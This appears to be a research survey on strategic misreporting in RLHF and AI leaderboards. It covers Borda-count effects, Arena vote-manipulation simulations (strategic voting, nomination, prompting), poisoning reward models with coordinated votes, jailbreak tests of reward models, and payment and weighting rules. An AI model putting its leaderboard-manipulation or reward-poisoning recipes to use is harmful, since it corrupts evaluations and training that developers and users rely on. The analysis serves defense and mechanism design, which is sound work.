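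Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a wider family of strategyproof rules for people whose preferences are weighted sums of fixed features. Their "voting by issues" holds a separate vote on each pair of responses the finished model will have to choose between. A rater's weights affect each vote only by determining which response the rater favors, so exaggerating them has no effect. The vote can also set the probability of each response. If 70% of raters favor one, the model might give it 70% of the time, which has the same average effect as letting a randomly drawn rater decide. Fully describing the strategyproof rules that use chance remains an open problem.

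Ordinary RLHF also belongs to this family if raters always choose the response they prefer and the training questions are typical of those the model will later face. The finding that existing methods reward lying rests on a different assumption about what happens after the reward model is fitted. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model gives responses in proportion to the votes, whereas the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticize select the policy with the highest score, so a small change in the weights can switch the response completely. Most providers push the model toward high scores without fully maximizing them, which probably leaves some reason to lie. Raters can also gain influence by answering more consistently than they honestly would.

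Random dictatorship can do worse here than the limit of 1/k, because responses can now leave people worse off than a random choice would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy. As in the humor example, the bad cases have a few people who care a lot and a majority that mildly disagrees.

Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. The researchers fitted weights to people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, and random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four datasets. The language model data came from 2,387 people. Random dictatorship left some of them worse off than random responses would have, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare. These results show how much welfare random dictatorship loses when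 people are honest, not how much they would lie under other rules. The researchers also inferred how strongly people feel partly from how consistently they answer, and the two may differ.

### Strategic raters and corrupt data

Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) apply the approach of poisoning research to RLHF in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They assume that a limited share of the data is corrupt, for any reason. Kleine Buening and colleagues set no limit on how many raters lie, but they assume that each one lies only to get a result they prefer.

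Random errors do less damage than strategic lies. Suppose 90 of 100 raters give a feature a weight of 0.1, and the provider uses the sum. If the other ten answer at random, their weights roughly cancel and the sum stays close to 9. If those ten all report −1, the sum falls to −1 and the outcome flips. Under the median, 50 raters would have to report −1 to flip it. A test with random errors could therefore make the sum look much safer than it is.

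Random dictatorship is strategyproof but not robust. With 100 raters, a saboteur decides one time in a hundred and can choose the worst response available. A method that limits each rater's influence but still lets a rater gain a little by exaggerating can be robust without being strategyproof. The provider often can't tell self-interested exaggeration from sabotage. The rater who exaggerated a liking for bullet points gained 0.01 and left the others 9.9 worse off, which looks just like sabotage.

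### What applies to personalized systems

The impossibility results apply to whatever users share, so they don't cover weights that affect only their owner. Wojtowicz and colleagues restate an older result that helps explain why. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favorite item from a menu that their own report can't change. When raters share one policy, each person's menu has to depend on what the others want, which causes the loss of welfare. When each user has a separate policy, the menu can include every response the model can give. Each user is then a dictator over only their own results, so nobody else loses. Any remaining reason to lie comes from how the provider estimates and applies these users' weights, not from a conflict with other users.

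The shared parts of a personalized system include the default behavior for people who never adjust anything, the starting weights for new users, and the safety limits. The theorem rules out a good strategyproof rule for only some of these. A majority vote works for a choice between two options, such as whether the model may swear by default. For a single number, such as how much risk to allow, the provider can use the median or another fixed percentile of the reports, as long as each person has one ideal level and likes the result less the further it is from that level. The impossibility applies to choices among three or more options that people may rank in any order, such as several sets of safety rules.

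The shared features of a reward-feature model are harder to protect. Kleine Buening and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues both assume that the features are fixed before anyone reports, so neither paper's guarantees apply when a provider learns the features from the same comparisons. Taking the median of everyone's weights on a feature doesn't help if a group of raters has already changed what that feature measures.

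## Model leaderboards and strategic voting under the Borda count

Providers usually pool all raters' comparisons and fit a single Bradley–Terry model, though a few take medians or let a randomly drawn rater decide. Public leaderboards also rank AI models by pooling visitors' votes and fitting this kind of model. Pooling comparisons amounts to using the Borda count, which gives each option a point for every option a voter ranks below it and adds up the points across voters. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by misreporting under this rule.

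### Why pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data. They call it "hidden context." It can be the rater's identity, a passing mood, or the instructions the rater was following. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda counts, where

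BC(a) = the average, over all responses b, of the probability that a beats b

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give any response any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large positive or negative scores, because otherwise the score of a response that never wins would fall without limit.

At the best fit, no small change to a response's score improves the match with the data. Ignoring the penalty, this means that the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

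Average win rate can differ from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 students each lose 1 point from reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 20 points. The average student gains 3.2 points, but students prefer the response with the grant information in only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower. More comparisons wouldn't help. The researchers proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit.

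### Gaining by ranking a rival last

The low-income students might try to correct this by misreporting their preferences, and the Borda count often lets a minority do so when there are at least three options. Suppose five raters compare responses A, B and C. Three raters rank them B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, B, C. A first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1 point.

| Reports | A | B | C |
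|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| A's two supporters report A, C, B | 7 | 6 | 2 |

A's supporters only have to lie about one pair, choosing C over B. B still beats A by three votes to two, but B's average win rate falls from 80% to 60% while A's stays at 70%, so the reward model scores A highest. If only one of them lies, A and B tie at 70%.

The lie works because the provider picks the response with the highest overall score. If the provider instead gave responses in proportion to the votes on each pair, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume, the lie would gain A's supporters nothing.

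Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from voting theory, where the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already implies it. They didn't test whether raters lie.

### Distributional preference learning

The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, shows the provider where raters disagree. It gives each response a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. The more raters disagree about a response, the wider its range. One version describes the range with a mean and a variance, and the other gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

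The researchers tested both on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models had no information about which criterion applied, but the mean-and-variance version still detected the mixture. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in its scores when it trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it trained on both.

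They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test pairs for which its scores matched the raters' choice of the more helpful response.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
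|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores didn't help by itself, and both versions initially did worse than the ordinary model. The improvement came from the cautious setting, which scores a response by the bottom 1% of its range. A harmful but helpful answer has a wide range, so its cautious score is low. The figures show which responses the reward models scored higher, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with those models.

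Cautious scoring would also change what a strategic rater should do. A group that praises harmful answers can't easily raise the bottom of those answers' range while honest raters keep rejecting them. But the group could reject every refusal, which would lower the cautious score of refusals too. A small group might be enough, because only the worst opinions count.

In a follow-up, *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) pointed out that separate ranges for each response can show that some people dislike response A and some dislike response B, but not whether they are the same people. Their method learns a set of complete reward functions, each meant to fit one group. It starts with random candidates, shuffles the comparisons, and goes through them one at a time, keeping the candidates that get each comparison right until one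 is left. Repeating this with new shuffles favors candidates that fit different groups, and small random changes then produce new candidates to test.

On the same jailbreak test, using the average score over the set gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6%. Using a cautious score gave 15.0%, slightly worse than the best result from distributional preference learning. The method doesn't need to know which group each rater belongs to, so raters who all told the same lie could presumably get their own reward function.

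### Strategic votes on a leaderboard

The largest tests of strategic voting on AI comparisons concern leaderboards. On Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by their scores. Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It sells AI developers detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. Developers have a reason to cheat because a high rank can bring them customers and investment.

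*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated several ways to raise a model's rank, using a public dataset of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, calculated for each vote | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic voting by a simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
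| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 votes on chosen prompts | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

In the calculated version of strategic voting, the attacker receives random pairs of models, works out how each possible vote would change the target's score, and casts the vote that helps the target most. Many of these votes are on pairs that don't include the target. Every model below second place could rise by at least one place, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten.

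The simple rule, which needs no calculation, is that the attacker votes for the target if it is in the pair and otherwise votes for the worse answer, just as A's supporters chose C over B. This rule lifted 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the calculated version. It may work better near the top because the stronger of two other models is more likely to be a close rival there.

Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total, and was possible for many models. Moving one up 15 or more places took more votes and was possible for fewer models. The models that were easiest to move up had many others just above them, so a small gain in score put them ahead of several at once.

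An attacker has to recognize the target model even though Arena hides the models' names and filters out answers that reveal them. For models with public parameters, Fleisig and colleagues calculated the probability of an answer's text under each candidate model and picked the model with the highest probability. This method was right more than 80% of the time for almost all the models they tried. For three OpenAI models with private parameters, they compared the answer with a new one from the suspected model, and were right only 40% to 50% of the time, versus 25% for guessing. They consider this good enough for the simple rule. But their main results assume that the attacker always recognizes the models, and an attacker who often supports the wrong one would need more votes.

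### Adding models and choosing prompts

Strategic nomination means entering extra models to help a target. In the earlier example, suppose someone adds a response D. B's three supporters rank D third, just above C, and A's two supporters rank D second, between A and B. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, A now gets 12 points and B gets 11. A wins even though everyone ranked the responses honestly and no one changed their mind about A and B.

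For each target, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the existing model whose copies would help the target most. One model rose from 19th place to 4th this way, but most gained between one and seven places. A milder form of the effect may occur without any cheating. When the researchers removed whole families of models from the data, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places. Some of this movement came from having fewer votes, since removing the same number of votes at random also changed the order.

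A developer can also enter copies of its own model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can help the developer even when voters are honest and all share the same preferences, because with a finite number of votes, the ranking depends partly on luck. If three developers enter equally good models, each has a one in three chance of coming first. If one of them enters a second copy, it has two of the four equal entries, and its chance rises to one half.

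Hays and colleagues' solution is to make each developer rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. In the example, the developer must rank one copy above the other. If the lower-ranked copy scores higher by chance, its score drops to that of the other copy, so the developer's chance of coming first goes back to one in three. Hays and colleagues proved that the most a developer could still gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes on each pair. The ranking rule removes the gain from copying one's own models, but not necessarily the gain from adding a model that hurts a particular rival.

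In strategic prompting, an attacker asks questions that the target model answers well. In the simulations, Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. Some models changed rank after only 500 added votes. Blocking unusual languages wouldn't be enough to stop this, because choosing prompts by other traits, such as whether they involve math or creativity, also raised models by up to 14 places. Even a strategyproof voting rule wouldn't prevent strategic prompting, because the attacker can vote honestly every time and so doesn't need to misreport.

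The size of these gains is less certain than the figures suggest. Fleisig and colleagues copied existing votes in languages such as Hungarian and Croatian instead of collecting new ones, and they accepted any language with at least 20 votes. A model that got lucky in a few dozen votes would have those votes copied thousands of times, while a real attacker would have to win new comparisons. They also found that models gained more when their best language had fewer votes, as one would expect if luck explained part of the effect.

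The same caution applies to the rise of 45 places, which came from combining nomination with prompting, without strategic voting. Only nine models rose by more than ten places with this combination.

### What an attack costs

All of these results come from simulations on past votes. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to move the live rankings. The number of votes an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the total votes on the leaderboard. Some of Arena's specialized leaderboards have about as many votes as the dataset, but its main text leaderboard has more than five million, so 2% would be about 100,000 votes.

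*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of such an attack:

cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of votes × cost per vote) + cost of building a tool to recognize the target

If the site notices accounts that cast more than 50 suspicious votes, an attacker needs 40 accounts for 2,000 votes and 2,000 accounts for 100,000. Making accounts harder to get, or catching suspicious patterns sooner, therefore hinders an attacker even if it doesn't stop every false vote. The site's early protections were weak. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a small live test in October 2024 in which researchers used a program to get past both of the site's bot checks.

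### Defenses and their limits

Fleisig and colleagues recommend requiring voters to log in and looking for people whose votes always help one model. They also suggest limiting how many comparisons a voter can skip, because an attacker can skip pairs until the targeted model appears. These checks work less well when the false votes are spread across many people, or when each person mixes a few false votes with honest ones.

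Another defense is for the site to count votes with the harmonic Borda count, which Nauru uses in its elections. It gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. In the example with five raters, B beats A by 4 points to 3.5 when everyone is honest. If A's supporters rank B last, B still wins by 3.67 to 3.5, because moving B from second place to third lowers its score by only 1/6 of a point per voter.

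Visitors to a leaderboard don't rank every model, so Fleisig and colleagues adapted the rule. Their version ranks the models by their wins over other models, then gives less weight to wins by models lower in that ranking. This adjustment ranges from zero, which gives the ordinary method, to one. The table shows how well it limited strategic nomination and how closely the new ranking agreed with the ordinary one, measured by Kendall's τ.

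| Adjustment | Largest rise | Average of each model's best rise | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer 0.75, which nearly halves the largest rise but slightly increases the average. A full adjustment makes the average much worse. They chose the setting on the same data they used to test it, so it might work less well on another leaderboard. They tested it only against nomination, but it should also weaken strategic voting, since a vote for a model in 50th place over a strong rival would count for only about a quarter as much as a vote for the top model. However, it could also slow the rise of a good new model that was unlucky in its early votes.

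Strategic prompting needs a different remedy, because the individual votes are sound and only the mix of questions is skewed. A site can group similar prompts and give each group the same total weight, so 10,000 extra votes in Croatian wouldn't make Croatian count for more. But someone still has to choose the groups, and if Croatian counted as much as English, a few hundred votes in Croatian could change the ranking substantially.

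### From leaderboards to reward models

A reward model trained on users' votes has some of the same weaknesses, most directly its vulnerability to strategic voting. For example, users who want a more flattering assistant could choose a flattering answer whenever they see one, and choose the worse answer when neither is flattering. They wouldn't have to identify which model wrote an answer, since they can see the flattery in the text.

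Nomination applies less well here because the provider normally generates both answers, so users can't add copies of a third. The provider's choice of answers can still have a similar effect. If it mostly compares formal answers with weak alternatives, users will choose the formal ones more often, and the reward model may overrate formality.

Strategic prompting probably has a narrower effect on a reward model than on a leaderboard. A leaderboard gives each model one score for all prompts, so wins on Croatian prompts raise its overall rank. A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it can learn that people who write in Croatian like a certain style without favoring that style for everyone. Some of the effect may still spread to other prompts, especially if the training data has few other examples of a subject.

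The numbers from *Leaderboard Hacking* don't apply to reward models. A leaderboard has thousands of votes on each of a few dozen models, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, by generalizing from similar text. A false vote can therefore affect responses the voter never saw. How many false votes it takes to change a deployed assistant is a question for research on poisoning through product feedback.

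Personalization removes part of the problem, because the rater's identity is no longer hidden context when the provider records who made each comparison. The Borda count still matters for anything the provider fits to pooled votes.

### Whether AI can find profitable misreports

A person who wants to vote strategically could ask an AI system how to do it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark meant to measure how well language models vote strategically. In each of its 600 small elections, the model receives its own true ranking, the ballots of four other voters and the voting rule, then submits a ballot. A program checks every possible ballot to find which ones would get the model a better result than an honest ballot.

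The paper describes the test but doesn't report results for any language model, so the benchmark can't yet show whether AI systems find profitable misreports. It gives only reference points, such as the success rate of a random ballot. In elections where a profitable misreport exists, that rate is 22% overall and 12.8% under the Borda count.

In elections this small, however, finding a profitable manipulation isn't difficult. Five options allow only 120 rankings, so any AI system that can write and run a short program can try them all. The harder problem in practice is that voters rarely know how others will vote. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules with only partial information about the other voters. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count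 very profitably. They did poorly against instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, even though a voter with full information can often manipulate that rule too.

The best evidence on language models comes from matching rules, which assign people to places such as schools or jobs. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings on behalf of applicants. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first admits applicants who ranked it first, so an applicant can gain by putting a less popular school at the top. The models often misreported under this rule, which usually got the applicant a better place. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, which also leaves some room for manipulation, their misreports often left the applicant worse off.

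The models reported their true preferences about 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, a rule that is strategyproof for applicants, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. People often misreport under such rules even though it can't help them. But under top trading cycles, another strategyproof rule, Gemini reported truthfully only about 70% to 90% of the time.

The experiment tested matching rather than voting, and the models knew everyone's preferences, but it shows that language models can find and use a profitable misreport when the rule is simple. People who now answer honestly because they don't understand a rule might end up misreporting if they let an AI system answer for them. This makes it more important for providers to choose rules that don't reward lying.

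An attacker can change most models' positions on a leaderboard by voting for the target model when it appears and against the better answer when it doesn't. Finding this strategy doesn't require AI, which would be more useful for recognizing the target's writing and for casting thousands of votes that look as if they came from different people.

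## Payments and weighting rules that reward truthful feedback

A provider can also discourage misreports by changing how a report affects the person who makes it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules without payments. With payments, a provider can choose the outcome with the highest total value and still make honesty everyone's best strategy. If the provider can check the answers later, it can also encourage honesty without payments by giving accurate raters more influence. Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not published results.

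### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

The standard payment rule is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a suitable pricing rule makes honest bidding a dominant strategy in an auction. Economists largely ignored this result for a decade, according to Ausubel and Milgrom in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s.

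Each participant reports how much money every possible outcome is worth to them. The provider picks the outcome with the highest total, then charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose three groups will share one model and value two candidates as follows.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |

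The provider picks X. Without group 1, Y would have won by 7 to 2, so group 1's participation reduces the other two groups' combined benefit from 7 to 2. Group 1 therefore pays the difference of 5 and keeps a net benefit of 1. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing, because X would still have won if either had been absent.

Group 2 would prefer Y. If it claims Y is worth 6 to it, Y wins 9 to 8. Group 2 then gets a model worth 4 to it, but the other groups' total falls from 7 to 3, so group 2 pays 4. Its net benefit drops from 1 to 0. Without payments, the same lie would have raised its benefit from 1 to 4.

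The rule works for any number of participants and outcomes, because each participant's net benefit is

own true value of the outcome + others' reported value of it − the most the others could have had without this participant

A participant's report cannot change the last term. When the participant reports honestly, the provider maximizes the sum of the first two terms and so chooses the outcome that is best for that participant.

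VCG also accounts for how strongly people feel, which a median can't do. In the earlier example, where two raters strongly dislike humor and three mildly like it, VCG chooses less humor. Nobody pays, because removing any one of the five raters wouldn't change the result.

### Two routes for raters who disagree

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose one method that personalizes and another that trains a single model for everyone, but only the second comes with a guarantee of truthful feedback.

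The personalized method resembles a reward-feature model, with a shared representation of responses and separate parameters for each person. The researchers prove a bound on how far each user's policy falls short of the best one. Part of the bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, and part depends on how many comparisons that user has made. A provider can also sort users into a few clusters and train one model per cluster. These results assume that users answer according to their true preferences, so they don't show whether a user could gain by lying. Clusters would probably give users another reason to lie, because members of a cluster share a model.

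In the single-model method, raters give a probability to each possible answer instead of choosing one. Park and colleagues show how a rater could exploit this. In their example, one rater gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6, and all the others give it 0.2. The provider takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and rescales these to add up to 1. The first answer gets 1/3. If the rater who gave 0.6 reports 13/15 instead, the lowest probability for the second answer falls to 2/15, and the first answer gets exactly 0.6.

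The remedy is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. The provider chooses the probabilities that minimize the total distance from everyone's reports, and charges each rater for the extra distance they impose on the others. Suppose distance is the squared difference, and three raters report probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the first answer. The provider chooses the average, 0.33. If the first rater falsely reports 1, the average rises to 0.47 and that rater's own loss falls from 0.071 to 0.018. But the charge rises from 0.036 to 0.142, so the rater's loss and charge add up to 0.160, compared with 0.107 for an honest report.

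The guarantee relies on the provider being able to enforce the charges, and on a rater's loss being the distance between their true opinion and the result, plus the charge. The second assumption fixes how much every rater cares about the result relative to the charge. If the first rater cares ten times as much about the result as assumed, their loss is 0.747 if they are honest and 0.320 if they lie, so they do better by lying. In ordinary VCG, this rater could report a higher value, but here raters report only a list of probabilities, which can't express how much they care.

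Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing systems don't charge raters. They suggest a government could do so through taxes, or a large AI company through negative payments. In their experiments, they compared the accuracy of personalized reward models and showed sample outputs from combined ones, but didn't test whether charges make people honest.

### Fine-tuning one model for several paying groups

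Charges are more plausible when the participants are organizations that already pay for a service. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The platform maximizes the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

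Without payments, groups have the same kind of incentive to exaggerate under this rule as they do with personal weights under a KL penalty. A group that values every response above zero, but not all equally, can gain by understating the value of its least favorite, whatever the other groups report. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for most cases in which a group values some response at zero.

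Suppose two equally large groups share a model that initially gives responses A and B equally often. The platform uses a KL penalty with β = 1. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 values them the other way round. With honest reports, the model still gives each response 50% of the time, and each group's benefit is 0.75. If group 1 claims that B is worthless, A appears 62% of the time, which raises group 1's benefit to 0.81 and lowers group 2's to 0.69.

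Each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others, including any change in the penalty. In this example, group 1 pays 0.03 if it is honest and 0.12 if it lies, so lying lowers its net benefit from 0.72 to 0.69. Sun and colleagues prove that every group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. The provider has little freedom to set lower charges, because under common penalties such as KL divergence, any other payment rule that ensures honesty can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

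The guarantee weakens slightly if the platform uses inexact copies of the reward models. If the copies are off by at most ε on any response, a group with w members can gain up to 2wε by lying.

Computing the charges takes a lot of computation, because the platform has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. One shortcut avoids the extra training by using versions of the model saved during the main training run. But those versions depend on the group's own report, so the charges no longer strictly guarantee honesty. Another shortcut stops each extra training run early. This keeps the guarantee, but some charges may become negative, and the platform would then have to pay the group.

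In experiments with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, one group wanted harmless answers and another wanted funny ones. A second pair of groups disagreed about summaries. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences with the other group got a model it valued more, but the charge exceeded the gain in every case. The researchers tested only these two kinds of lie and chose among a limited set of blended models instead of training a new model for each report.

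These groups' rewards all have the same maximum, so a group can't report unusually strong preferences. It could still overstate its size and pay the higher charge. A small, rich hospital might find this worthwhile, and the platform would then count people who don't exist when training the model.

### Giving accurate workers more weight

A platform that doesn't want to handle payments can use influence as the reward. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study services such as navigation apps, which ask the same workers for feedback over many rounds. A worker might compare two statements, one saying that a road is congested and the other that it is clear, and report the probability that the first is right. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports and fine-tunes a language model on the result. Later it learns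 from road sensors which statement was true, and multiplies each worker's weight by

1 − α × (the worker's average squared error)

where α sets how quickly weights fall. Workers want as much weight as possible over all the rounds. If a worker believes that the probability of congestion is q and reports r, their expected squared error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected squared error is smallest when the reported probability r equals the worker's belief q, so honest reporting is best in every round. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.40 from reporting 1.

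Other rules that reward accuracy can encourage lying. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a worker gets a weight of 1 for being within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for being within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker whose honest estimate is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it and 0.6 from reporting 0.8. Hao and Duan also prove that Hedge, a common method that reduces weights exponentially, rewards some exaggeration.

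"Regret" here means how much the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the single most accurate worker. With N workers and T rounds, and α set to (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), Hao and Duan prove that

regret ≤ 3√(T ln N / 2)

For five workers, the regret bound is about 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. Taking the median also gives workers a reason to be honest, but its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds because it does not use workers' past accuracy. If the platform's later checks are wrong with probability at most ε, a worker's best report is within ε of their true belief.

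Hao and Duan tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were busy. The method beat five alternatives. Both that task and the traffic example have right answers, but a provider can't check later whether a user really preferred the funnier of two replies.

Peer-prediction payments reward people according to how their answers compare with other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these payments can bring out truthful subjective answers when there is nothing to check them against. However, honesty is usually the best strategy only if others are honest too, and a group can sometimes earn as much by agreeing on an answer in advance.

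Hao and Duan's result also requires workers to care only about their weight. A resident who wants less traffic on their street could report congestion there and accept a lower weight later. Many people who give feedback to an AI assistant similarly want to change what the system does.

### A two-party model without payments

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) states a truthfulness theorem that needs neither payments nor checks. In its model, an owner selects some of an AI model's outputs, favoring those it likes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the next version on them. The public then shares or upvotes some of the new version's outputs, and those selected outputs join the training data. The cycle repeats indefinitely.

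According to the paper, the model ends up producing whichever of the owner's favorite outputs the public likes best. Truthful reporting is then weakly dominant, meaning that a lie never helps and may hurt. This doesn't conflict with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the rule is a dictatorship in which the owner decides and the public only breaks ties.

The model makes the strict assumptions that preferences never change, each new version exactly reproduces the selected outputs, and both parties care only about the final result, however long it takes. It also assumes the public has a single set of preferences, so it leaves out conflict between users.

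The owner may not always get its way under the selection process described. Suppose both parties choose from large pools and the public's selections carry over fully to the next round. Output A is worth 1 to the owner and 0 to the public, while output B is worth 0 to the owner and 10 to the public. Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by e¹ × e⁻¹⁰ = e⁻⁹, so B comes to dominate. An owner who claimed that A was worth 11 would make A dominate instead, and so gain by lying. The theorem therefore seems to hold only if the public's selections count for much less than the owner's. The paper's simplified equations make the next version match the owner's selection exactly, but then it is hard to see how the public influences the model at all.

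Falahati and colleagues ran simulations that fit their predictions, including one with GPT-2 in which the two sides preferred different response lengths. The simulations show where the model ends up when both sides follow their true preferences, but don't test whether either could do better by lying.

### Unpaid users and multiple accounts

Consumers who rate an assistant's answers don't expect to be charged for their influence. With millions of users, most VCG charges would be too small to be worth collecting, and calculating them exactly would take an extra training run for each user. A provider could give everyone a fixed credit and subtract the charges from it, since a fixed amount doesn't change anyone's incentive to rate truthfully. But people could then collect more credit by opening more accounts.

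Extra accounts also undermine the charges. In the example with models X and Y, suppose group 2 registers twice, and each account claims that Y is worth 5 and X is worth nothing. Y wins by 13 to 7. If only one of the two accounts were removed, Y would still win by 8 to 7, so neither account pays anything, and group 2's benefit rises from 1 to 4. Auction researchers have long known about this weakness. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives an example in which a bidder buys two items for a total of 2 by bidding under two names, when a single bid for both would have cost 5. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out that false identities are much easier to create in online auctions than in traditional ones.

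Hao and Duan's weights have a similar problem if new accounts start at full weight. With five workers and 500 rounds, a worker whose squared error averages 0.24 falls from a weight of 1 to about 0.002, and could return to 1 by opening a new account. In their analysis, newcomers start with less weight than existing workers, which removes this gain but makes honest newcomers wait for influence.

Checking identities would stop people from posing as several users, but it wouldn't stop real people from colluding. If groups 2 and 3 both claim that Y is worth 8, Y wins by 16 to 8. Neither pays, because Y would still win by 8 to 7 if either one were absent. They get 4 and 3 instead of 1 each, and the total value falls from 8 to 7. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) found that collusion does substantial damage to VCG only when the colluding group is large, but its bidders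 compete for separate items and collude by bidding less. When everyone shares one model, two colluding participants can be enough to do substantial damage. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) accepts that no auction can be immune to every coalition and focuses on bidders who would lose if they were honest, as groups 2 and 3 would here.

The payment rules therefore suit a few organizations that have contracts with the provider and can't easily register twice. Even then, the provider would have to watch for agreements between them, which departments of the same company could easily make.

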